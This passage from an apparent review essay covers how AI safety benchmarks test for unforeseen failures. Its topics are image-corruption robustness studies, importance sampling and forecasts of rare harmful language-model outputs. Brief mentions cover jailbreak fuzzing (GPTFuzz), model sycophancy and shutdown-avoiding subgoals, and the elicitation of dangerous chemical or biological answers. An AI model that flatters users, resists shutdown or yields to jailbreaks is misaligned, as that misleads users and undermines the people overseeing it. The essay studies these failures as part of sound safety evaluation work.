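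Some of the assignments are debatable. Adversarial VQA and Adversarial GLUE both consist of inputs designed to fool a model, but the reviewers counted the first among the known unknowns and the second among the unknown knowns. There may be a good reason for the difference, but it shows how much the classification depends on judgement. Yu and colleagues regard the exact counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements". The main finding would hold despite many mistakes, because even if a third of the 170 known knowns belonged elsewhere, the rest would still make up more than half of the sample. The number of unknown unknowns is much more sensitive to mistakes, because removing one benchmark from the category would halve it and adding one would increase it by half.

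Neither of the two sets of tests that Yu and colleagues discuss in their review convincingly captures an event that nobody foresaw. Perez and colleagues had a language model write the questions for the first, which the review credits with discovering sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe) and instrumental subgoals (aims, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any other goal). AI safety theorists had predicted such subgoals years earlier. The second, LLMArena, has models interact with one another. The review connects it with herding, where each agent copies the rest, which economists have long studied in markets.

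Researchers who publish a benchmark for a failure already know about that failure. It can therefore have been an "unknown unknown" only before they ran the test, and anyone who uses the benchmark afterwards is testing for something known. The hope expressed in the 2021 agenda for benchmarks of black swans makes more sense if a benchmark is a way to discover failures rather than a permanent collection of them.

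An easier improvement is for designers to state what their benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 did so. Designers of a jailbreak benchmark might say, for example, that it doesn't cover attempts to manipulate a model over several messages. They can list only the omissions they have noticed, but doing so would at least discourage others from treating a good score as proof of general safety.

### Tests that nobody writes by hand

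The definitional objection applies only if a person writes each test case, which several methods don't require. In fuzzing, a software testing technique, a program changes a few seed inputs in many ways and keeps the changes that cause failures. GPTFuzz does this with prompts meant to bypass a language model's safeguards. Yu and colleagues count GPTFuzz among the known unknowns because it searches for new examples of a harm that the testers already have in mind.

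A benchmark can contain situations that nobody has imagined, even if it only combines familiar conditions. Suppose a driving simulator has 20 conditions, such as rain, low sun or a cyclist, each of which can be present or absent. It can generate 2²⁰ scenes, or just over a million. The designers chose the conditions but have pictured hardly any of the combinations, and the car may fail only when four particular conditions occur together. But if ice is not one of the conditions, no scene will include it until somebody thinks to add it.

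Model-written tests extend the search beyond a fixed list of conditions. A language model can quickly produce thousands of questions, including many that its operators would not have thought of. Because it learned from existing text, though, its questions are likely to resemble dangers that people have already described. It may also share the blind spots of the model it tests if both learned from much the same data. Multi-agent tests such as LLMArena can reveal behaviour that no one put into any single test case, but only behaviour that the simulated environment makes possible. A simulation of robotaxis would have shown the backlog of requests for human help during the San Francisco blackout only if its designers had included the human helpers and a limit on how many requests they could handle.

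Users supply the situations in records of real use, so these records do not depend on anyone's imagination. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to estimate the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The idea comes from a method for estimating how often a naturalist will meet a new species. If 80 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 80 in 1,000, or 8 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to situations that have occurred too rarely for a model to handle them reliably.

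Li and colleagues developed a version that lets testers check the result after every session and stop once it is low enough. They tried it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new kind. Such a method can put an upper bound on the rate of unforeseen kinds of failure without listing them, which the definitional objection might seem to rule out. But one in ten is a very lenient standard, and by the rule of three, getting below one in a million would take about three million sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The bound also gives every kind of failure equal weight, however harmful, and it applies only if future use resembles the recorded sessions or differs from them in a way the testers know.

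All these methods need a judge, human or automatic, that can recognize a failure. Li and colleagues looked for specific failures only in the 1,033 sessions that an earlier automatic judge had scored low, and treated the other 3,968 as free of failures. That is acceptable for trying out a statistical method, but a session in which the agent finished its task and caused damage the judge missed could have received a high score. Li and colleagues describe ways to correct for an unreliable judge by having people check some of its decisions, but this works only if those people can tell that something has gone wrong.

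Testers can reduce this dependence by grouping a model's responses by their patterns instead of sorting them under labels chosen in advance. Yu and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" separated into groups such as planning an attack and playing a role in a story. Some harmless-looking prompts that produced harmful answers ended up close to prompts already known to be unsafe. A tester can notice an unfamiliar group of responses before anyone has named the problem, but a person still has to recognize it as a problem.

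## Have robustness scores measured more than known shifts?

A good benchmark score may be evidence about how a model would handle events that nobody foresaw, even though no benchmark can include those events. This depends on whether a model that has learned to cope with some strange inputs also copes better with inputs that are strange in a different way. The 2021 agenda proposed training models on unusual situations to prepare them for later ones, which assumes that robustness carries over in this way.

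Image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, are convenient for testing whether robustness to one kind of distortion carries over to others, because researchers can distort a picture in many ways without changing the right answer. Their experiments show that robustness carries over less than you would expect from the scores, and mostly between distortions that look alike.

### ImageNet-C and how to train for it

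ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and volcano. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's validation pictures damaged in 15 ways, called corruptions. Some add random specks, some blur the picture, some imitate snow, frost or fog, and others are digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five severities, so every picture appears in 75 damaged versions.

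The simplest score is the average error over all of these versions. Researchers also use the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model with AlexNet, an early neural network. If E is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$CE_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. A model that makes as many mistakes as AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier at the time, misclassified 23.9 per cent of undamaged pictures and had an mCE of 76.7.

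To improve on this, researchers turned to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. They left out the benchmark's own 15 corruptions, since the model would otherwise be tested on corruptions it had been trained on. AugMix, one of the best-known methods, applies random sequences of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results into one image. It also penalizes the model for classifying altered copies of the same picture differently. Another method, Patch Gaussian, adds noise to a square patch of the picture.

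In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepAugment. It takes a neural network built to compress or sharpen images, damages it at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, and then passes each picture through it. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that nobody designed individually. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6. On a larger network the combination reached 44.5, compared with 51.7 for the same network trained on about a billion labelled Instagram pictures instead.

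### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

ImageNet-C's corruptions are synthetic, because a program applies them to existing pictures. Real pictures also differ for reasons that nobody can write as a formula, such as the choice of objects, the lighting or the photographer's habits. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to these natural ones.

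One of their natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The photographs were not deliberately blurred or distorted, yet every standard model was less accurate on them than on the original test.

Comparing models by their accuracy on a shifted test set can be misleading. Suppose model A falls from 80 per cent on the ordinary test to 75 per cent on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90 to 76. Model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test because it is a better classifier in general, but it lost 14 points and model A lost only 5.

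Taori and colleagues therefore asked how accurate a model is on the shifted test compared with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They took 78 standard models, trained without any special method for robustness, and fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The line is straight once both accuracies are converted with the logit function, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. If β(x) is the predicted shifted accuracy for a model with ordinary accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

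$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicts 68 per cent for a model with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy, and the model reaches 71, its effective robustness is 3 points.

A training method can raise this number by making a model worse. If ordinary accuracy falls a lot and shifted accuracy falls only a little, the model ends up above the line but is less useful on both tests. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method brings about:

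$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model with the robustness method. The distinction between effective and relative robustness mattered for adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered very slightly to make it misclassify them. On a test of whether models give consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so on average they did worse than the original models.

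On ImageNetV2, a model's ordinary accuracy predicted its shifted accuracy almost perfectly, and most robustness methods did not raise shifted accuracy above that prediction. The difference between actual and predicted shifted accuracy is called effective robustness. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. The main method that did help was training on much larger and more varied collections of pictures, but it did not help reliably. One such model scored 2.1 points above the prediction, while another, trained on 300 million pictures, scored 0.23 points below it.

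The correlation is low partly because nearly all models lie close to the line, and such small departures from it are hard to predict from any measure. ImageNetV2 is also an odd test of whether a model can handle fog or blur, because it contains no more of either than ordinary photographs do. Some of its difficulty may come from how its makers selected the pictures. A later analysis estimated that the usual accuracy drop of 11 to 14 points shrinks to 3.6 after correcting for a statistical bias in the selection.

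None of this rescues the broader claim for ImageNet-C. If its score measured robustness in general, models that did well on it should also have lost less accuracy on new photographs, whatever the reason for the loss. Taori and colleagues reached similar results with their other natural shifts. Some single corruptions, such as brightness or Gaussian blur, predicted a few of these shifts better than the average score did, but models trained on those corruptions did not become much more robust to the shifts. (They could not test training methods that give guarantees over a whole set of distributions, since they knew of no such models for ImageNet.)

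### The reply from real blurry photographs

*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputed this conclusion. To test whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared real blur with synthetic blur. The table shows the error rates they measured for ResNet-50 with different kinds of training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C's blurs | Error on real blurry photographs |
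|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| With random noise ("speckle") | 62% | 56.9% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

The two columns come from different pictures, so only the changes within each column are informative. Every augmentation that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur, and adversarial training made both worse. But a gain of 20 points on the synthetic test corresponded to a gain of only 7 on the real photographs. A developer could have used ImageNet-C to choose the best of these training methods for blurry photographs, but its scores would have overstated the improvement.

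Real blur resembles synthetic blur, so moving from one to the other is a fairly small shift. ImageNet-R provides a larger one. It contains 30,000 cartoons, sculptures, tattoos, toys, pieces of embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9 per cent of them after ordinary training and 53.2 per cent after training with DeepAugment and AugMix, neither of which had included any embroidery. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same categories hardly changed (7.9 and 8.0 per cent), so the gain on ImageNet-R did not come from better classification in general.

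The gains largely failed to carry over to two more data sets. In the first, models learned to recognize kinds of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from pictures of North American storefronts. They misclassified 27.2 per cent of new pictures from the same region and 28.6 per cent of those taken with an older camera, but 56.7 per cent of storefronts in France. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4 per cent, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1. In the second, models had to identify clothes. Their average score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 when the size, viewpoint or zoom changed or when something hid part of the garment, and no method raised it above 58.3.

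Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps with blur and embroidery because it alters textures and other local details, which teaches a model to depend less on them. It does not change the overall look of a storefront, such as a French pharmacy. They call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which goes too far given the results on storefronts and clothes. The evidence better supports their other conclusion, that robustness is not a single quantity and researchers should test several shifts at once.

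The two teams disagreed less than their abstracts suggest, and mainly over which shifts should count. In an appendix, Taori and colleagues reported that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Both teams therefore had evidence that training on synthetic distortions can help with some natural shifts, and both had found others where it did little or nothing.

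### How much of the gain came from resemblance?

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offered a way to predict where the gains would carry over. They suspected that leaving the 15 corruptions out of training was not enough to keep the test fair, because some augmentations produce nearly the same effects. AugMix, for instance, may overlay several shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur, one of ImageNet-C's corruptions. In a small experiment, models trained with shifts and other geometric changes did far better on motion blur than models trained on undistorted pictures, although none had trained on blur itself. Training with colour changes did not improve performance on motion blur.

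To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a classifier that had received only standard training. Its last hidden layer represents each picture as a list of numbers, or features, which they call f̂(x). They describe a transformation t by the average change it causes in those numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

Two transformations are similar if they move the features in a similar direction by a similar amount, even if they work quite differently. An augmentation method can produce thousands of different transformations, so the next problem is how to compare all of them with one corruption. Mintun and colleagues look only at the closest one. Their minimal sample distance is

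$$d = \min_{a} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

where a runs over a large sample of the method's transformations and c over random instances of the corruption.

The researchers took the minimum distance, even though the closest transformation might be one in a hundred thousand, because a model can learn from rare examples. An average distance would miss the effect of those examples. When the researchers trained models on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

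They then built 512 augmentation methods from every possible combination of nine simple operations and trained a model with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that models tended to make fewer mistakes on a corruption when their augmentation method was closer to it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features represent it poorly.

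If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the old benchmark nor the augmentations used in training. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in the same feature space. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, bright sparkles, and patterns of concentric waves. The researchers set the severities so that a model with ordinary training would perform about as well on the new set as on the old one, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

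The last column of the table shows how much of each method's improvement over the baseline on ImageNet-C remained on the new corruptions.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment (operations chosen to raise ordinary accuracy) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
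| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| ANT (noise that another network learns to make harmful) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in artistic styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian were practically tied. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage and Patch Gaussian almost none. Patch Gaussian had taught its model to handle noise, and ImageNet-C contains a lot of noise. (For ANT and the two rows with DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used models that others had trained with different settings, so those shares are rougher.)

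Five other models, whose robustness did not depend mainly on augmentation, did about as well on the new set as on ImageNet-C, or better. One of them, a small vision transformer, had an error of 44.5 per cent on the old corruptions and 41.1 per cent on the new ones. The new set was therefore not simply harder in some way that the baseline results didn't reveal.

DeepAugment with AugMix still beat the baseline by 9.4 points on distortions that neither method was designed to address. This is the best evidence from the period that augmentation can prepare a model for something unfamiliar. But three of the ten corruptions account for 85 per cent of the total improvement. The error fell by more than 30 points each on blue sample noise and single-frequency noise, and by 15 on concentric waves. On the other seven, the average gain was only 2 points, and the model did slightly worse than the baseline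 on checkerboard and sparkles.

Blue sample noise may not belong in the set. Mintun and colleagues admit that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and that their measure may have failed to detect the similarity. The average over ten corruptions depends heavily on which ten are chosen. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 for the baseline.

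Mintun and colleagues compare this to adjusting a model until it does well on the test set, after which nobody would trust its score. ImageNet-C has millions of pictures but only 15 corruptions, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. For judging whether a model can handle a new kind of corruption, the sample size is 15, and researchers had been comparing their methods on the same 15 for years. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions for use during development, but they are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

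The similarity measure may also explain why Taori's and Hendrycks's teams reached different conclusions. Gains on synthetic corruptions should carry over to natural shifts that resemble them, such as real blur, but not to others, such as foreign architecture. Mintun and colleagues did not test this on natural shifts, so it remains a hypothesis, although the results for blur and storefronts fit it well.

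### LAION-C and models trained on the web

The experiments up to 2021 mostly used models trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million fairly clean photographs. Developers have since trained vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and these models do much better on ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) doubt that the higher scores prove greater robustness. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and badly compressed images. ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on such a collection.

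Hendrycks and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2020. Training on Instagram pictures cut one model's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent. But the drawings and cartoons in ImageNet-R, which ImageNet's makers had excluded, are common on Instagram, so the researchers could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that model.

Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common even on the web. They applied each at five intensities to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs, which gave more than 130,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models and, in a laboratory, 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The table gives the accuracy of the best person and the best model on each distortion.

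| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws everything in short, bent lines | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 63.4% | 98.6% |
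| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers it with small pieces of other pictures | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model, an EVA model, averaged 67.5 per cent over all six distortions. The best human average was 55.2 per cent and the typical one 47.0, whereas earlier studies had found people far ahead of machines on distorted pictures. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the best human average combines the top scores from groups of about six students. Larger groups would probably have included someone better. This could change whether people or the model came out ahead on vertical lines, but is unlikely to do so on the checkerboard, where the gap is 35 points.

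These results are evidence that modern models have gained something more general than familiarity with blur. The older ResNet-50 averaged 19.9 per cent on the same test, where guessing would give about 6. Some bad photographs in the training data seem unlikely to explain, on their own, a rise to 67.5 per cent on such unusual distortions.

But the distortions may be less new to these models than they look. Many recent models, including the EVA family, were trained partly by masked image modelling, which means filling in hidden parts of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models do so well when shapes or stickers cover the object. If so, Mintun's explanation applies again. The models' largest advantages over people are on the two distortions that cover the picture and on the checkerboard, which changes only the brightness of each square. On the other three, which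 break up edges and textures everywhere, models and people are about level. This is only a plausible explanation, because no one has measured the distance between masking and LAION-C's distortions as Mintun and colleagues did for AugMix.

Li and colleagues think some models also use the visible background to pick the right category when stickers hide most of the object, about 92 per cent of it at the strongest setting. A patch of sea can help a model pick "boat" from the test's 16 categories, but it would be little help to a rescue drone that must detect whether there is a boat in the water at all.

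Li and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the distortions beforehand. They took a large model that had averaged 57 per cent and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with LAION-C's own distortions, which raised its average to 88 per cent. Part of the increase may come from tricks that work only on these distortions, but it shows that the pictures still contained enough information for a much better result. The model was about 30 points less accurate before it had trained on these distortions, whereas a model with fully general robustness would have gained little or nothing from the extra training.

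Even where models match people, they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with a statistic called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, they will agree on 52 per cent of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 66 per cent, κ is about 0.3, the middle of the 0.15 to 0.45 range that Li and colleagues report. So a person who checks a few pictures and finds the model as good as they are has learned little about which pictures it will get wrong. The remaining failures are likely to surprise the model's users, and surprise is the part of Taleb's definition that depends on the observer.

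### Robustness or general ability?

Effective robustness was meant to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, but LAION-C's main results don't include that correction. The models that are most accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures are mostly also the best on LAION-C, but the relation isn't exact. Three models with almost the same ordinary accuracy, between 85.4 and 85.6 per cent, score 36.4, 42.2 and 47.1 per cent on LAION-C. General ability therefore cannot explain everything the benchmark measures.

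Scores on some other robustness benchmarks closely follow general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship across many models in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting better general ability as progress on safety. For ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that an earlier classifier had got wrong, the rank correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 97.9 per cent. For ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the models of the time, the correlation with a combined score on 12 ability tests was 81.5 per cent, about the same as between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams. For a standard adversarial attack on images, the correlation was −41.8 per cent, so the more accurate models tended to be easier to fool. These models were adversarially trained, and stronger training of that kind usually lowers ordinary accuracy,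 which probably accounts for part of the negative figure. Ren and colleagues give no figure for ImageNet-C, but they observe that early research on corruptions proposed scores that corrected for ordinary accuracy and that later work moved away from them.

A collection of one model's failures may reveal little about the failures of the next. Taori and colleagues had already seen how quickly a test like ImageNet-A can become easier. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to zero, but above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Something similar happened with Swag, a test of common sense that excluded questions existing language models could answer. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59 per cent and a human expert 85. Two months later, the new model BERT scored 86.

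A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. If better models misread fewer odd photographs, their users are safer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers will improve such scores anyway by making better models, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist. General ability is one of the few things that could help a model handle a black swan nobody has described, and web-trained models' results on LAION-C are consistent with that. But people also give more capable models more important work, so the failures that remain may do more harm.

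### Corruption tests for multimodal models

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that accept both text and images. GPT-4o averaged 54.1 per cent on LAION-C and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2, slightly better than the typical participant but well below the best specialized vision models. Both date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times, so these figures are not a reliable guide to current systems.

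In 2026 researchers were still building on ImageNet-C to test newer multimodal models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) examines how the type and severity of visual corruption affect models that reason about images, and argues that models for safety-critical uses should be tested with everyday corruptions. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts ImageNet-C's scheme to a broad range of multimodal benchmarks. According to *RemoteShield* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images of the Earth, earlier studies found that corruptions substantially affect multimodal reasoning, in ways that differ between tasks and model families. Other studies had shown that a model may change its answer when a user rewords the question, a source of variation that image classifiers did not have. *RemoteShield* notes that researchers have rarely tested Earth observation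 models on corrupted images and reworded questions together.

Such tests are worth running because people upload blurry photographs. They measure reliability under known conditions, which many users need more often than protection against black swans. But the LAION-C argument applies more strongly to these tests. Developers of multimodal models also train on enormous amounts of web data, so a model that reads a foggy street sign correctly was most likely trained on many images of foggy streets.

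They also still test only whether a model gives the right answer about a picture. An AI agent that read a blurred invoice correctly would pass, even if it then paid the invoice twice. The 2021 agenda had called for interactive environments with random shocks to catch errors like this, where a capable system takes the wrong action. Image corruptions can't replace those environments.

Mintun's advice to keep a set of dissimilar distortions for the final test would make multimodal scores more informative, especially if testers also reported how much of a gain remains on that set. The advice is harder to follow than it was in 2021, because testers need to know what a model was trained on to choose distortions that are new to it. Li and colleagues could search LAION because it is public, but outsiders can't search a training set that a company keeps secret. New distortions also stop being a reliable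 test of unseen shifts once they are published, because developers can train on them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, and their experiment shows how far its scores would rise if someone did.

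## Can rare failures be found or estimated before deployment?

Developers can find many rare failures before release, and often estimate how frequent they will be, if the failures arise from kinds of use they can already sample. Random testing is slow because, by the rule of three, it takes about 30 million tests in a row without a failure to be reasonably sure that a system fails less than once in 10 million uses. Researchers need fewer tests if they target situations where failure is likely, or measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate. Both methods depend on assumptions that may not hold after release.

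### Searching where failures are likely

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who chose its starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

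A program that predicts failures could save most of this work, but it needs failures to learn from, and the finished agent almost never fails. The researchers therefore used records from the agent's training, which show the starting positions that led to its many early failures. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the risk of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

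| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time needed, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time needed, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

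The researchers also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures in training. This usually found failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent. The agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

The predictor also helped choose between agents. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so the testers could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

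This method assumes that an agent's earlier versions failed in ways related to its present weaknesses. If the finished agent has a weakness that none of its predecessors had, the predictor may steer testers away from it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which caused little trouble in their two simulations.

### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search for the hardest cases finds failures quickly but does not show how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws situations from a distribution q that contains more of the dangerous ones than the real distribution p, and then gives each failure a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

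$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i)$$

where c is 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a car fails only on ice, which occurs in 1 of 10,000 real scenes. The testers put ice in half of their 1,000 test scenes, and the car fails in 100 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000. Random testing would need 50,000 scenes on average to find one failure.

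If the outcome is partly random, the most precise estimate comes from a q that draws each situation in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If one of two equally common situations is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, it should therefore be drawn only ten times as often. Using their predictor in this way, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, compared with 11,000 under random testing. For the humanoid they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to take account of every way the agent can fail.

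An error in q can make the estimated failure rate misleadingly low. If the imaginary car also fails in fog, and the testers have made fog extremely rare in their tests, any single run will probably contain no fog. The testers will then report a rate that is too low, with no sign that something is missing, even though the estimate is correct on average over many runs.

### Forecasting from near misses

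Importance sampling still requires the tester to produce failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast failures from a test in which none had occurred.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a thousand refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester who sends each query once learns only whether the model passed or failed, but the elicitation probability also measures how likely the model was to fail on the queries it passed.

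The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

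Setting S to 1/n in the third step gives the forecast score

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

and the corresponding probability is exp(−e^(−Q)). (The paper prints the formula for Q with the wrong sign in front of b.)

This invented example uses two points instead of ten. The most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0006 per cent, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 0.012 per cent. The line through these points has a slope a of about −8.0 and an intercept b of about −24.6.

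| Number of queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12.0 | −2.49 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.0 | −2.20 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.8 | −1.91 | 0.11% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | −1.63 | 0.6% |

Each tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by a quarter. The probability rose 20-fold between the two measured points. At that rate, it would reach 4.8 per cent at 100,000 queries and soon pass 100 per cent. The score prevents such impossible forecasts because it grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the worst query has a 0.6 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, a user who sends it 500 times has about a 95 per cent chance of getting the behaviour at least once.

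Jones and colleagues have two reasons to expect a straight line. The first is extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest of many draws approaches one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an exponential tail, whose logarithm is a straight line. The second is an analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink predictably as developers use more computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar rule. Neither reason proves that a particular model's scores have a Gumbel tail, so the method needs experimental support.

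### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a model without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training.

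Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the worst-query settings, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores and assumes that they follow a bell curve. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, although a forecast with no bias would be too low half the time.

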